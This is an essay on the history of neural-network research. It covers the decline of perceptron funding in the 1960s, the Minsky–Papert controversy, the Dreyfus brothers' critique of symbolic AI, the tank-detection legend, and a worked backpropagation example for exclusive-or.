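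Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for Rosenblatt's ONR funding in the late 1950s and early 1960s, doubted that more money would have helped. He thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the components of the time. Yovits had worked for an agency that chose not to fund a bigger project, so he had some reason to remember the choice as sensible. But Rosenblatt himself had called motor-driven weights "intolerable" for very large systems.

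Yovits also recalled that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. ONR could still work with him, and Yovits did not suggest that the lack of a clearance was why other agencies turned him down.

ARPA's preference for symbolic AI could have contributed to the decline of perceptron research, since it was already having an effect while perceptron groups were still active. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Olazaran cites, estimated that the agency supplied about 75% of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964. Most of this went to a few centres, chiefly MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon, which gave symbolic researchers the best access to computers. SRI's network group did not get a computer for simulations until June 1964, four years into the Minos project. Until then, its engineers had to build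 hardware to test an idea.

O'Brien gave a different account of Rosenblatt's funding at a memorial tribute in July 1971. He said that "only a few years ago" Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in research grants. Rosenblatt then became "a victim of the Mansfield amendment", and the money "melted like summer snow". The amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 allowed the military to fund only research directly relevant to a military need.

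The amendment could have cost Rosenblatt grants in the last year or two of his life, but it came too late to explain why he failed to win larger ones in the mid-1960s, or why the Stanford groups left. O'Brien also said that the money disappeared "within a few years", which does not fit well with a restriction that was less than two years old when he spoke. Growth in American science funding had been slowing since about 1965, and agencies had begun asking for more practical results. O'Brien may have blamed the amendment for a loss that had started earlier.

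The sums are also hard to reconcile. Denicoff cited the usual size of an ONR grant, while O'Brien added up money from several agencies, perhaps including support for the work on rats and planets. But Yovits believed ONR was Rosenblatt's main, and possibly only, source of support. Grant records could settle the disagreement, but Olazaran had to rely mostly on people's memories and could not establish when the cut came.

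### Was there a campaign?

Berkeley (1997) writes in *A Revisionist History of Connectionism* that, in the standard history, Minsky personally brought about the fall of neural networks with Papert's help. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, an engineer who promoted neural networks in the 1980s, gave one such account, describing a campaign by Minsky and Papert to discredit the field and divert its funding to symbolic AI.

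There is good evidence that Minsky and Papert wanted to stop the spread of perceptron research. Minsky told Olazaran that he and Papert began working out the theory when people were trying to get money for bigger machines that did not seem promising. In *One AI or Many?* Papert admits that they were partly motivated by seeing money and effort wasted. Rosen recalled that Minsky considered SRI's work a waste of time and "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

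In a 1981 New Yorker profile of Minsky, the journalist Jeremy Bernstein wrote that Minsky and Papert "set out to kill the perceptron", or, at least, "to establish its limitations". The first part is often quoted as a confession, though the words are Bernstein's. But Minsky did tell Bernstein that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those".

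Berkeley argues that the hostility was mostly a later invention. Minsky, Papert and von Neumann had all worked on networks. In Berkeley's view, converts to neural networks in the 1980s exaggerated the old division because they wanted their approach to look like a complete alternative. Berkeley also points out that in 1972 Minsky published a proof that neural networks can imitate any finite-state machine, a simple kind of abstract computer. But the book containing the proof first came out in 1967, so it is weaker evidence of Minsky's later interest in networks than the 1972 date suggests.

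Berkeley is right that the boundary was loose in the 1950s, but some of the hostility was real at the time. In 1962, Rosenblatt wrote of "the extent of the controversy within the scientific community since 1957" over the value of the perceptron. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert described a "therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a mistaken view of the brain before it could trouble engineering and AI. The quarrel predated the revival of the 1980s, although the revival gave people reasons to simplify it.

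The timing is a greater problem for the idea that a campaign against perceptrons succeeded. Minsky's early criticism could have influenced funders, and researchers at SRI certainly knew about it. But both Stanford groups had worked on the training problem for years without solving it, and each wanted to work on something else. They could well have left perceptron research even if Minsky had never mentioned perceptrons.

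### Failure, fashion and exaggeration

The training problem is the best-documented cause. Hawkins described it in 1961, Rosenblatt listed it among unsolved problems in 1962, and Nilsson wrote about it in 1965. All three were writing before there was a collapse to explain, and two of them were building the machines. The training problem also explains why so many people became discouraged at about the same time.

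Funders were more patient with symbolic AI than with perceptron research. Symbolic researchers had unsolved problems too, but disappointments such as machine translation had not ended their support. Denicoff thought that any new field makes 80 or 90% of its progress in the first few years, after which funders move on to something more exciting. The brain theorist Michael Arbib has attributed the decline of perceptron research to changes in funding and fashion. ONR's Yovits, who helped organise three conferences on self-organising systems in 1959, 1960 and 1962, recalled that interest declined afterwards. But Denicoff's rule should have applied to both approaches, so something else must explain why only one lost its support.

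One reason is that symbolic AI had more impressive results. Berkeley gives the example of STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra problems written in a restricted form of English. Minsky claimed that it understood English. Later critics pointed out that this was an exaggeration, but no network of the time could do anything that looked so much like thinking. A funder in 1965 who compared STUDENT with a machine that still made mistakes on familiar map symbols could reasonably prefer symbolic AI, even if both results were narrow.

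Some histories blame Rosenblatt for promising too much, but symbolic AI survived similar claims. In 1970 Life magazine published an article about Shakey that quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said this, and the SRI researchers complained about the article, but Rosen told Olazaran that it was good in some ways and had made them well known. ONR had also wanted publicity for the perceptron, because it needed to justify its spending to the public. Rosenblatt's publicity certainly annoyed his critics, and overselling may have made his disappointing results look worse.

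### How a narrow result became a general verdict

Olazaran studied the perceptron controversy using ideas from the sociology of science. He assumes that scientists can always interpret a result in more than one way. A dispute reaches *closure* when one interpretation becomes accepted and its opponents no longer have the people, money or equipment to challenge it. Later researchers treat the accepted interpretation as a fact and forget that it was ever disputed.

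Researchers interpreted the perceptron theorems in at least two ways. Block thought they described the limits of a first step and gave a reason to study larger networks, while many symbolic researchers thought they showed that the whole approach was a mistake. The theorems could not settle the disagreement because they did not cover networks with several adjustable layers, about which Minsky and Papert offered only an intuitive judgement.

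Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the success of the second reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own money and recognised authorities, which needed to establish that its approach was the right one. An early example is *Computers and Thought*, the most important anthology of early AI. Its editors, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, announced in 1963 that they were favouring symbolic work because progress in the rival approach was "barely discernible". They included two papers on pattern recognition but none on neural networks. Students who learned AI from the book would have had little reason to think there was another approach.

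Papert's own explanation in *One AI or Many?* is similar. AI researchers were looking for a single mechanism that could account for every kind of intelligence, and their funders rewarded claims that a project would have uses far beyond its immediate product. In that culture, people were likely to take a proof that perceptrons were bad at some tasks as proof that neural networks were bad in general. Papert was defending himself, but his explanation fits how people used the book.

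Olazaran's account explains why the field did not recover after 1969 better than it explains why the first groups left in 1965 and 1966. A student who wanted to work on networks in 1970 would have needed a supervisor, a computer and a grant, and people who thought the matter settled controlled most of these. But Olazaran gives technical failure less weight than the evidence supports. He holds on principle that the winning side's superiority results from the closure of the controversy and so cannot have caused it. If he assumes this in advance, his history cannot test it. His own interviews show that researchers on the losing side agreed that they could not train the networks they needed, which was a practical obstacle whichever reading people accepted.

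### How far to trust the recollections

Much of this evidence comes from interviews Olazaran did in the United States in autumn 1989. He also exchanged letters with participants and used technical reports, published papers and earlier interviews. By speaking to people from both sides and from ONR, he preserved information that appears in no published paper. But he did the interviews more than twenty years after the events, when neural networks had become popular again.

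The revival gave each side a reason to change its account. Researchers who had abandoned networks could now say that they had been on the right track and had lacked one method. Minsky and Papert had reason to play down a victory that no longer looked final. In 1981, before the revival, Minsky said that the book had stopped research on perceptrons. He joked that it was "too good", because it had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students. According to a report from a 1988 conference, he regretted its chilling effect.

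Estimates of how much perceptron research there had been also grew. In 1969 Minsky and Papert wrote that "perhaps as many as a hundred groups" had experimented with Rosenblatt's model. Twenty years later, Minsky remembered "maybe thousands of projects" in the early 1960s, a figure that makes the collapse look much more dramatic.

Widrow had no obvious reason to mislead, but he may have misremembered when his network research ended. He dated it partly by Hoff's departure for the chip maker Intel in "about 1965 or 1966", yet Intel was founded in 1968. Hoff might have left Stanford earlier, or Widrow might have changed direction later, although Widrow's antenna paper shows that he had found other work by 1967. Rosenblatt and Block had both died before Olazaran began, so he could not ask them about the failed grant applications or their reaction to the book.

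The most reliable testimony is therefore supported by documents from the time or comes from witnesses who had little reason to invent it. Testimony about the training problem meets both criteria. Rosen's and Papert's statements about hostility are also believable, since Rosenblatt had already complained of a controversy in 1962 and Papert's admission reflected poorly on him. Claims about who persuaded a funder to do what are the least reliable because they depend on private conversations.

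### What would count as suppression

To suppress a rival approach, someone would have to use control over money, jobs or publication to stop the work, for reasons other than an honest judgement of its merits. Criticising the approach, competing for its funds or hoping that it fails is not enough. The researchers working on it might be unable to answer because the attack was secret or because nobody would publish their reply.

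Publishing *Perceptrons* does not meet this standard, because anyone could check the proofs, and Block answered them in print the following year. The conference debates do not meet it either, because Rosenblatt could defend himself there. Circulating private drafts would come closer if Minsky and Papert had sent them to funders while keeping them from the researchers they criticised. Hecht-Nielsen's description of a campaign is not by itself evidence that they did this, and anyone could read some of the main results by 1967.

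Feigenbaum and Feldman did use editorial power to exclude neural networks from their anthology. They openly called this a bias and gave their reason, and they had no power to stop network researchers publishing elsewhere. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on networks and taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, complained of Minsky and Papert's "intellectual indifference and political hostility" to his discoveries. In the complaint as Olazaran quotes it, Grossberg describes their attitudes but doesn't say they used their positions to deny him a post or a grant, which would be a much stronger case.

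ARPA had the most power over the field, and its decisions did more than any book to determine who could afford to work on AI. It heavily favoured symbolic research, and some of the people SRI had to win over disliked perceptrons. But a funder that backs the approach it thinks more promising is doing its job, even if it turns out to be wrong. A letter or memo in which Minsky or Papert asked an agency to reject Rosenblatt's application for reasons unrelated to its quality would be evidence of suppression. Olazaran, who studied closely how each side won allies, cites no such document.

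## What did the Dreyfus brothers mean by a branch point?

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus used "branch point" to mean a moment when a field could still go in either of two directions and researchers knew too little to rule one out. They thought AI had reached such a moment in the 1960s, that researchers had committed to symbols too early, and that they faced the same choice again twenty years later. Their paper appeared in *Daedalus*'s 1988 special issue, *Artificial Intelligence*, directly after Papert's opening essay. The contributors had met at Los Alamos to argue about early drafts.

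### Similar records, different fates

Dreyfus and Dreyfus begin by comparing what the two groups claimed. In 1958 Simon announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create". By 1959 Rosenblatt was calling the perceptron the first machine "capable of having original ideas". The brothers date the first successes of both approaches to 1956, before Rosenblatt had described the perceptron.

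Symbolic AI and perceptrons also disappointed in similar ways. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1969 that perceptrons usually did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the tasks became harder. Three years later the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed symbolic AI for Britain's Science Research Council and reached much the same verdict. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the same multiplication of possible sequences that Papert had calculated for checkers. In networks, the explosion takes the form of a growing number of units, as in Rosenblatt's construction with one unit for every possible image.

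The brothers conclude from this that it is a "retrospective illusion" to think symbolic AI won because it was on the right track. In their view, both programmes had good ideas and serious problems that nobody had recognised.

The comparison is fair as a summary of the whole period, but nobody could have made it in 1965. Lighthill's review came more than five years after the two Stanford groups had given up perceptrons, and funders had to judge by the results available at the time, which favoured symbolic AI. Symbolic AI was sometimes penalised too, as when British funding for AI fell sharply after Lighthill's report.

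### The expectation of a theory

The brothers' main explanation is philosophical. By a theory, they mean a set of elements that have the same meaning in every context, together with rules relating them. Plato thought people used such theories in mathematics and perhaps in ethics, but he did not extend the idea to everyday skills, as Leibniz later did. Leibniz wrote that the unwritten practice of a trade could be written down too, because it was "just another theory", only more complex. Hobbes had already described reasoning as a kind of addition. By 1976 Winograd was describing his AI research as a search for the "atoms" and "particles" of knowledge.

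Someone raised in this tradition expects every orderly activity to have a theory, whether or not anyone has found it. Symbolic AI then looks like the obvious method, because a programmer only has to find the theory and write it down. A network that sorts patterns correctly looks incomplete if no one can state its rule.

Many researchers also thought Alan Turing had settled the matter in favor of symbolic AI by showing that a symbol-manipulating machine could compute anything computable. The brothers answer that this confuses two kinds of symbol. The zeros and ones of Turing's machine need not stand for anything, whereas symbolic AI needs symbols that stand for things like chairs and birthdays. A digital computer can simulate a perceptron, as the IBM 704 did in 1958, without containing any symbols that stand for such things.

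According to the brothers, symbolic AI's early results also looked better than they were because people assumed that thinking and pattern recognition were separate abilities and that thinking was more important. Perceptron researchers needed a great deal of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, while Newell and Simon's programs were proving theorems. The brothers object that this ranking ignores how experts work. A chess master recognises positions, and the brothers thought everyday reasoning depends on recognition in the same way.

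### Motive, cause and timing

As evidence of prejudice, the brothers quote the passage in *Perceptrons* about a "therapeutic compulsion". Minsky and Papert wanted to dispel a "holistic" or "Gestalt" view that they considered mistaken and feared would haunt AI as it had haunted biology and psychology. Holism here is the view that some wholes cannot be understood by analysing them into separate parts.

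This is good evidence of why two people wrote a book. To show that the same attitude caused the collapse, the brothers would need to find people who gave up networks, or refused to fund them, because of it. They offer Newell and Simon, who end their lecture on physical symbol systems by declaring that the study of logic and computers "has revealed to us" where intelligence resides. "Revealed" does sound more like faith than like a hypothesis. But Newell and Simon gave the lecture about ten years after the Stanford groups left, and they had never worked on perceptrons. Widrow, Rosen and Nilsson had worked on them, and they talked about the training problem instead.

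Perceptrons were also an odd target for a prejudice against holism, because they were only partly holistic. What a perceptron learns is spread over many weights, but it decides by adding up the weighted outputs of separate small detectors. Rosenblatt admitted, in a passage the brothers reproduce in an endnote, that perceptrons had little of the human tendency to organise what is seen into wholes. Papert noticed the same ambiguity in the networks of the 1980s, remarking in *One AI or Many?* that they appealed both to holists and to behaviourists, who divide the mind into very small pieces.

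The timing is even harder to explain, because a constant prejudice cannot by itself account for why interest in networks fell and then rose. The tradition the brothers describe is more than two thousand years old. It was present when ONR began to fund the perceptron, in the early 1960s when, by their own account, both approaches looked equally promising, and in the mid-1980s when researchers rushed back to networks.

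It might explain why people forgave one approach more readily than the other. Funders did keep supporting symbolic AI after machine translation failed. The brothers would have a strong case if they could show that referees in the 1960s gave philosophical reasons for treating similar setbacks differently in the two fields, but they cite no referees' reports that show this.

Their point about thinking and pattern recognition fits the dates better, since it concerns how people judged results as they arrived. Each new theorem prover would have widened the apparent gap. But the brothers mix this with a practical reason that could have swayed a funder with no philosophical opinions. They write that, with the computers then available, network researchers seemed able to do only "speculative neuroscience and psychology", while symbolic programs were on their way to being useful.

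### A degenerating research programme

In 1988, the brothers said symbolic AI looked like "a perfect example" of a degenerating research programme. The term comes from Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked in London and proposed judging a series of theories over many years instead of one theory at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), this radically revised Karl Popper's way of separating science from non-science.

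In Lakatos's scheme, the researchers in a programme share a core idea. When something goes wrong, they keep that idea and change the assumptions around it. The programme is progressive if those changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away failures.

The physical symbol system hypothesis was the core of symbolic AI. The brothers divide the changes around that core into three periods of about ten years each. From 1955 researchers concentrated on search methods, and from 1965 on microworlds. From about 1975 they used frames, scripts and similar structures to try to solve the common-sense knowledge problem. The brothers say this problem had "blocked all progress in theoretical AI for the past decade". Simon had predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

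The word "theoretical" matters because there had been practical progress. Stephen Graubard, the editor of Daedalus, reported substantial agreement that expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules in a narrow field) were a technological breakthrough. People disagreed about whether these systems had contributed anything to science.

The brothers also made the decline look more sudden than it was. They wrote that Minsky's mood had changed completely in five years, from expecting a solution within a generation to calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever attempted. They dated the first remark to 1977, but it comes from a book published in 1967. In his 1992 account, Hubert Dreyfus corrected the interval to fifteen years.

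Even if symbolic AI was a degenerating programme, that proves less than the brothers wanted. Lakatos accepted that such a programme can recover, and thought it reasonable to keep working on one as long as people were honest about its record. Perceptron research would have deserved the same label in 1965, when several years of work had produced no dependable way to train more than one layer. Its return in the 1980s is a good reason not to treat the label as final. Hubert nevertheless wrote of symbolic AI in 1992 that there was "no reason to think it could ever succeed".

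In 1988 the brothers were more careful about the alternative, neural networks. They thought networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail", as symbolic AI had. The one advantage they saw was that networks, unlike symbolic AI, did not need every domain to have a theory.

### Features without names

Traditional AI researchers could still defend their expectation that a task has an underlying theory. A network may succeed because its hidden units discover the task's important features, in which case the network already contains the theory and researchers only have to extract it.

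The brothers tested this idea on a network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned family relationships. Hinton did not give it the features people use to think about families, such as generation and nationality, but after training, some hidden units roughly corresponded to them. Most, the brothers write, "cannot be interpreted semantically at all", and even the units with a recognisable meaning also responded to other things. The brothers add that in calculations with Hinton's model, networks with some random starting weights learned the relationships without any obvious use of the everyday features. They do not report how many starting points gave this result.

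They then concede that, in one limited sense, every trained network can be described by features. Take a hidden threshold unit with three on/off inputs, weights of 1, 1 and −1, and a threshold of 0.5. It comes on for four of the eight possible patterns:

(1,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1)

Someone could invent a word for this set, say "blick", and describe the unit as a blick detector. A unit in the next layer would detect certain combinations of blicks and other invented features, and so on up to the output. The brothers call these "highly abstract features". Any layered network of on/off units can be described this way, so the description is no evidence that the network has found the real structure of the task.

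They also argue that the features are unstable. Suppose training on one more example changes the third weight from −1 to −2. The pattern (1,1,1) now gives a sum of 0, so the unit no longer responds to it. The meaning of "blick" has changed, and the brothers infer that it was never a permanent feature of the domain.

The first argument is sound. The second is weaker, because scientists also revise their concepts when they meet a new case, and nobody concludes that they had no theory before. One more example might also leave most units almost unchanged.

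By 1992 Hubert and Stuart had a better test, which was to train several networks on the same task from different random weights and see whether they learned the same features. Their main case was NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. It received seven characters of text at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. According to Dreyfus, careful analysis of its hidden units found no consistent higher-order features across different starting points. The networks could have shared such features, so the result is some evidence that they didn't. But two networks might represent the same distinction, such as vowel against consonant, through different combinations of units, and comparing single units would miss it. Later researchers have revisited the question with much larger networks and better tools.

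### What counts as the right generalisation

In the last pages of their paper, the brothers raise doubts about networks that are as serious as their objections to symbols. A useful network has to *generalise*, which means giving suitable answers to inputs that were not in its training data. It should treat new examples of a type as it treated the old ones. The brothers ask what makes two things examples of the same type.

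They compare the problem to the number sequences in intelligence tests. Suppose a network has seen 1, 2, 4 and must supply the next number. At least two answers are reasonable:

| Situation | Rule | Next numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A cell divides in two, and so do all its descendants | Double the last number | 8, 16 |
| A cook makes straight cuts across a pancake, getting as many pieces as possible | Add 1, then 2, then 3 | 7, 11 |

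A network that continues 1, 2, 4 with 7 when its trainer expected 8 has followed a different rule that also fits the examples, rather than made an error in arithmetic. If the trainer reveals that the fourth number is 8, that rules out straight cuts through a pancake, which produce at most 7 pieces. But the next number could still be 16, if cells are doubling, or 15, if flat cuts are dividing a block of cheese. Knowing whether the conversation is about cells, pancakes or cheese usually settles the answer.

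Network designers dealt with this by limiting in advance the set of rules a network could learn, which they called its *hypothesis space*. Given the examples 1, 2, 4, a network that can only learn to multiply by a fixed number must answer 8. A network that can only learn rules in which the step grows by a fixed amount must answer 7. Either network will seem to have discovered the rule, although the designer made the decisive choice before training began.

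The brothers accept this for "toy problems", where everyone agrees on the right answer. They argue that in real life much of intelligence consists of generalising differently in different contexts, and that a network restricted to suit one context will lack the common sense to adapt to another. In 1992 Hubert added that the trainer, who picks the correct answers for the training examples, is supplying intelligence too. When circumstances change, as they did in the oil crisis of 1973, even the trainer may not know the new answers.

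This is a strong argument that a network does not learn from examples alone. But human brains also have built-in limits, so it does not show that such limits make a network unintelligent. The brothers partly admit this when they suggest that a network may need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to share people's sense of what is reasonable. It is still unclear whether a designer could find limits loose enough to work in many contexts but tight enough to exclude absurd rules.

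They also suggest that a brain-like network would not be enough. To learn from its own experience what people find appropriate, they argue, it must share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a body that moves like a human body and can be hurt. Dreyfus later gave the example that people see a shape and its mirror image as similar, which he attributed to the way human bodies are built. People would find a machine stupid, however consistent it was, if it treated mirror images as different but grouped together all objects with some red on them.

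A critic on a television programme countered with the case of Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not read braille with her hands, yet she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Hubert replied that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that had an inside and an outside and could move through the world. That is true, but it makes the requirement for a human body much looser. If hearing books read aloud could make up for so much missing experience, it is hard to say which parts of a human body a learner needs, and the brothers had no way of finding out.

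### The tanks and the weather

Hubert's most memorable example of bad generalisation is probably not true. As he told it in 1992, the US Army trained an early network to tell photographs of a forest with tanks from photographs of the same forest without them. The network also did well on photographs it had not seen in training. Then the researchers took more photographs, and the network failed completely on the new set. Someone noticed that the tanks had originally been photographed on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

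Hubert presented this as fact in his book. In an article published the same year, the brothers called it a "legend", and, as Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks*, they gave no source there either. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, collects many other versions, which differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and often they are photographed in cloudy weather instead. When Minsky told the story in 2011, the photos differed in how the two rolls of film had been developed, not in the weather.

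The investigation found no original experiment. It did find two possible sources:

- Laveen Kanal and a colleague, N. C. Randall, built a layered system at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s to find tanks in aerial photographs. Neither their 1964 paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention a failure. Kanal recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their method also appears to have removed overall brightness from the images before classifying them.
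- Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote in a 2013 email that the story came from him. About fifty years earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks, and had stood up to suggest that it was only telling a bright picture from a dim one.

Fredkin did not say that anyone had checked. The investigation's hypothesis is that he was responding to Kanal and Randall's work and that people who repeated his suggestion began reporting it as a discovery. This is plausible, but neither man's account names the other.

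Mistakes of this kind do happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described a project to recognise 54 classes of insect from photographs of specimens in alcohol. His student workers photographed one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The program learned to tell the classes apart by the bubbles instead of the insects.

These cases support only part of the brothers' argument. Dietterich's remedy, photographing the specimens in random order, does not require a machine with a human body. A person who saw the two sets of forest pictures without being told about tanks might well have sorted them by weather too. But someone has to realise that bubbles or weather could matter before they can arrange the photographs properly, and in both stories a person noticed the problem.

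### Papert's reply

Papert's essay in the same issue, *One AI or Many?*, replies to the idea of a branch point, although it never names the Dreyfuses. He retells the history of the field as the story of Snow White. Two sister sciences build models of the mind, one from artificial neurons and the other from programs. The second grows jealous over research money and sends Minsky and Papert into the forest to kill the first. They bring back a pig's heart instead, because their theorems covered only the simplest networks. Papert concedes that their book, *Perceptrons*, misleadingly suggested that such networks were the heart of connectionism.

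Papert then rejects the choice between the sisters because he thinks both sides made the same mistake. Newell hoped that all knowledge could be written as rules of a certain kind, and the new network researchers hoped that units and weights would explain everything. All animals share the chemistry of life, but this chemistry does not explain why tigers have stripes. Similarly, a mechanism common to all thinking, if there is one, might explain very little about how playing chess differs from falling in love.

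Papert wanted researchers to ask which tasks a given machine is good at. His example was a small network that had learned exclusive-or, the task a single threshold unit cannot do. It needed 2,232 rounds of training to master four possible inputs. Papert thought it more useful to find out why this task took 2,232 rounds, and which others would take more or fewer, than to be impressed that the network learned at all or to point out how slowly it did. He suggested that it was slow partly because the network had to store two lessons in the same weights, "yes" to one-zero and "yes" to zero-one, each of which would have been easier alone. He called this the cost of holism. It is sometimes small, as in a hologram, which stores a whole picture in every part of the film. Papert held that only mathematical study of the particular case could show how large it was, and that philosophical opinion was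 of little use.

The brothers had considered using networks for perception and symbols for logic, but thought this division of labour premature because neither approach had achieved enough. They also held that even a logician relies on a background of everyday understanding to see which step is relevant. If they were right, a separate symbolic part could not handle logic as a human expert does. Papert does not answer this argument or say how a network should choose between reasonable generalisations. But he had proofs that a simple perceptron handles some visual tasks easily and needs enormous resources for others, while the brothers based their claim about logicians on how expertise seems to the expert.

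Papert's view of the revival was close to the brothers'. He did not believe that better computers or new learning methods explained it, since the demonstrations were small enough to run on the machines of 1970. He credited a change in the culture, including a turn away from "hard-edged rationalism" towards holistic ways of thinking. Like the brothers' account of the collapse, this explanation leaves out what researchers knew how to do. A computer of 1970 could have run the exclusive-or experiment only if somebody had programmed it with the training method.

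He and Minsky also warned that the new theories might be "built on quicksand", because nobody had shown that methods tested on toy problems would work on large ones. Hubert had the same worry in 1992, when he compared network researchers to the symbolic programmers he had criticised in the 1960s.

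## Did networks with several layers overcome the objections?

Minsky and Papert had designed a network with hidden units that computes parity, but they doubted that anyone could train one. By the mid-1980s backpropagation had made training possible. Several people had already found versions of the method, but David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams of the University of California, San Diego, and Geoffrey Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon, made it widely known.

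### Replacing the step with a slope

A threshold unit's output rises from 0 to 1 in a single step. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the step, where it is infinite, so it never shows which way to move a weight. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, replaced the step with a smooth curve, the logistic function:

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The curve rises from near 0 to near 1 and passes through 0.5 when z is 0. Its slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which a program can calculate from the unit's output alone. The curve has to bend because several layers of straight-line units can do no more than one layer.

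Take a network with inputs xᵢ, hidden units hⱼ and a single output o. The weights into hidden unit j are vⱼᵢ, the weights into the output are wⱼ, and b and c are adjustable constants that do the work of thresholds:

hⱼ = σ(vⱼ₁x₁ + vⱼ₂x₂ + … + bⱼ)

o = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + c)

If t is the correct answer, the error is E = ½(t − o)². Changing a weight vⱼᵢ changes hⱼ, which changes o, which changes E. The chain rule of calculus gives the overall effect by multiplying the effects of these steps. It is convenient to give each unit an error signal δ, which measures how fast the error would fall if the unit's weighted sum rose:

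δ = (t − o) · o(1 − o) for the output unit

δⱼ = δ · wⱼ · hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) for hidden unit j

The learning rule then has the same form for both layers, with a small number η setting the size of the steps:

new wⱼ = old wⱼ + η · δ · hⱼ

new vⱼᵢ = old vⱼᵢ + η · δⱼ · xᵢ

The constants b and c change in the same way, as if they were weights on an input that is always 1.

The formula for δⱼ measures what each hidden unit should have done, which the groups of the 1960s had no way to do. If the output was too low and the hidden unit's connection to the output unit is positive, the hidden unit should have been more active, and the formula gives the amount. When there are several output units, the hidden unit adds up the signals from all of them. When there are more layers, the calculation repeats from each layer to the one before.

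Backpropagation is also efficient, because its backward pass takes about as much computing as the forward pass that produced the answer. Nudging each weight separately to see the effect would take an extra forward pass for every weight in the network.

### Exclusive-or with two hidden units

Two hidden threshold units are enough to compute exclusive-or. The first, h₁, turns on when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, so it computes "or". The second, h₂, turns on when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, so it computes "and". The output turns on when h₁ − h₂ > 0.5.

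| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the logistic function replaces each step function, the weights can stay the same and the thresholds become constants of −0.5, −1.5 and −0.5. For the input (1,0), the hidden units then have weighted sums of 0.5 and −0.5, so h₁ is 0.622 and h₂ is 0.378. The output is σ(0.622 − 0.378 − 0.5), or 0.437, when it should be 1.

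The output's error signal is (1 − 0.437) × 0.437 × 0.563, which is 0.139. The first hidden unit's signal is 0.139 × 1 × 0.622 × 0.378, or 0.033. The second has the same size but is negative, because that unit's connection to the output has a weight of −1. With η set to 1, the update is:

| Weight or constant | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | +0.086 | 1.086 |
| w₂ | −1 | +0.052 | −0.948 |
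| c | −0.5 | +0.139 | −0.361 |
| v₁₁ | 1 | +0.033 | 1.033 |
| v₁₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b₁ | −0.5 | +0.033 | −0.467 |
| v₂₁ | 1 | −0.033 | 0.967 |
| v₂₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b₂ | −1.5 | −0.033 | −1.533 |

Because x₂ was off, the weights from it do not change. Running the network again on (1,0) gives 0.497, which is closer to 1. But the output for (1,1), which should be 0, has risen from 0.424 to 0.490. Training takes many rounds partly because a change that improves the output for one pattern can worsen it for another. Multiplying all the original weights and constants by 10 gives a good solution, because it makes the curve nearly as sharp as a step and brings every output within 0.01 of the right answer.

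### The experiments of 1985 and 1986

Unlike the perceptron rule, backpropagation is not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists. It adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, and with hidden units it can get stuck in *local minima*, where every small change increases the error although a better solution exists elsewhere. Whether this mattered in practice had to be tested by experiment, and the experiments were small. In the table below, a sweep is one pass through all the training patterns.

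| Task | Input units | Hidden units | Sweeps in the reported run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 2 | 1 | 558 |
| Parity | 4 | 4 | 2,825 |
| Mirror symmetry | 6 | 2 | 1,425 |
| Family relationships | 36 | 30 | 1,500 |

The exclusive-or network needed only one hidden unit because its inputs were also connected directly to the output. Rumelhart and colleagues ran this task hundreds of times, with one or two hidden units, and the network got stuck in a local minimum only twice. The stuck network produced an output of 0.5 for two of the four patterns, and further training only made the weights bigger. Their student Yves Chauvin found that adding hidden units sped up learning, with the average number of presentations needed to learn the task falling from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32.

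Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained networks to compute parity on patterns of two to eight inputs. In the four-input network, the number of hidden units that came on depended only on how many inputs were off, and the output unit added them up with alternating signs. Minsky and Papert had worked out essentially the same design by hand for a Gamba machine, but here gradient descent found it, starting from random weights.

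The best-known results came a year later. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network to decide whether a row of six on/off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. They called its solution elegant. Each of the two hidden units had weights in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 on each side of the centre, with opposite signs on the two sides. Each of the eight possible patterns on one side therefore gave a different total, which only its mirror image on the other side could cancel. An asymmetrical row always switched on one of the hidden units, which turned the output off.

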